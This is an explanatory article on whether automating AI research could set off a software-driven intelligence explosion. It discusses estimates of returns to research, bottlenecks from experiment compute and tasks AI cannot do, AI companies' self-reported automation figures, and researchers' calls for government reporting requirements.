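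### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The simple model treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that this is implausible in AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of computation on tasks it can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Each has its own returns to research, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their own tasks ever faster, but the research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computation.

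The central estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52), based on efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew 2.4-fold. At that estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the process going.

The estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days in the data from 2023 onwards. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. The paper uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining work.

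The capability estimate assumes that the tasks AI can't do are the long ones. But deciding which experiment to run next might take a good researcher only an hour, and current agents are bad at it. If AI's time horizon gets longer without its judgement improving, the estimate is too high.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion, but is more confident that efficiency is the likely obstacle, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations. Measuring the growth of efficiency accurately would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold.

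### Experiments and the cost of an AI worker

Neither the simple model nor Tadepalli's includes the chips that researchers need for experiments, which already use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

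Better software may not let developers run more experiments. Suppose they find a way to train any given model with half as much computation. If they can keep testing ideas on models like the old ones, they can run twice as many experiments. But if they have to test ideas on models close to the new frontier, each experiment takes as much computation as before, so they can run no more than they used to.

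Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out whether researchers can substitute for experiments by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the cost of each. Their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data as meaning that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They also describe several ways around this bottleneck. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones. AI systems might get better at this, choose experiments more carefully, or find improvements that don't require experiments.

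Even a partial dependence on experiments could make an explosion much harder. Suppose research speed is proportional to the square root of the number of AI workers multiplied by the number of experiments. If the number of experiments is fixed, quadrupling the number of workers only doubles the speed. Progress then keeps accelerating only if r is above 2, rather than just above 1.

The amount of computation each AI worker needs affects this competition for chips. Suppose a company has a million H100s and uses half of them to run AI workers and half for experiments. If a worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it fully uses one chip. The company can then run 500,000 workers, but has only one chip per worker for experiments. If a worker needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the company can run 5,000 workers and has 100 chips per worker for experiments.

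Under the square-root rule, the workers that need less computation are 100 times as numerous as the others but do research only ten times as fast. An error in estimating the computation needed for human-level AI therefore affects the speed of research less than the size of the workforce. The company could also wait for its workers to become more efficient. If their efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the workers that need more computation will take about five years to become as efficient as the others.

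The starting cost affects how much research speeds up at the moment of automation, but it doesn't change r, so in the simple model it doesn't determine whether progress keeps accelerating. Even if r is below 1, a large enough initial jump could compress years of progress into months. Suppose software efficiency used to double every nine months, and automation makes the next doubling ten times as fast. If r is 0.7, the first three doublings take about 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6 months. In those three doublings, the company makes more than two years of progress in less than four months, but the eighth doubling takes seven months and the ninth takes longer than doublings did before automation.

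With more chips, workers and experiments would compete less for computing power. If better AI brings in more revenue, companies can buy more chips, use them to build still better AI and earn more again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But this loop depends on adding hardware, so it would be slower than a software-driven explosion.

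### Tasks that AI cannot do

Full automation may also take a long time. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks at almost no cost, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10 per cent. If every project needs a fixed amount of each task, research can go at most ten times as fast, because people can do only ten times as much of the remaining work as before.

The limit is much higher if extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of human work. For example, a team short of human judgement might try many more ideas and keep whatever works. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can replace another, the limit rises from 10-fold to about 370-fold. But that assumption comes from models of the wider economy, and nobody has measured how well it describes AI research.

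AI may also improve some kinds of algorithm but not others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes, each using half of the total computation. If AI improves only one, the total can never fall by more than half. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, so they expect bursts of progress, which could stop when the easy parts have little left to improve.

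Automation that keeps advancing might overcome these bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that AI could in principle cause explosive growth while people still did some tasks, if automation advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware. Their result supports a software-driven explosion only indirectly, because it also relies on faster progress in hardware.

### What AI companies report

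AI companies say their own research is already becoming automated. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that AI carried out 26 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent early that year. To calculate such figures, it divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It hasn't published the ratings for individual categories, so outsiders can't check them.

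OpenAI says practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so this work is already using chips that could be used for experiments. Google says it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or generating research ideas.

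These figures are all self-reported, and they are a better measure of how much companies use AI than of how much it speeds up research. For instance, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but much of that code may have been of little value. In a survey for Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study, from 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

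Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold estimate to test whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms have both been tripling every year, so the returns to research are 1. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score, so the loop sustains itself only if seven more points roughly triple research productivity. They put the threshold at about 15 per cent more research for each point.

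Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not strong enough over this period, even if the fourfold estimate is right, and they think it is probably too high. Research also depends on experiments, so it would not go four times as fast just because researchers were four times as productive.

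Even if the average is 9 per cent per point, however, the effect could have grown recently. If the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive, the last eight must have multiplied their productivity by about 3.1 to reach a factor of four. That is about 15 per cent per point, which would meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

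Figures from one company may also miss improvements that spread between companies. Suppose every gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but each gain leads to further gains 1.1 times as large in total. Burtsev shows that companies that share ideas, software and staff can cross the threshold together this way.

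### Researchers who think an explosion is possible

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues say they think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They describe the evidence for a software-driven explosion as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it is strong enough for governments to start preparing. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

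Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have better evidence than outsiders do, but also an interest in how people see their companies' progress. Clark has also given a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would meet the condition of full automation but might not cause an explosion, since the successor could be only slightly better and the one after that harder to build.

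Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI carries out, how quickly their algorithms are improving and how much experiments and training runs slow their research. They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would make estimates of r much more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.
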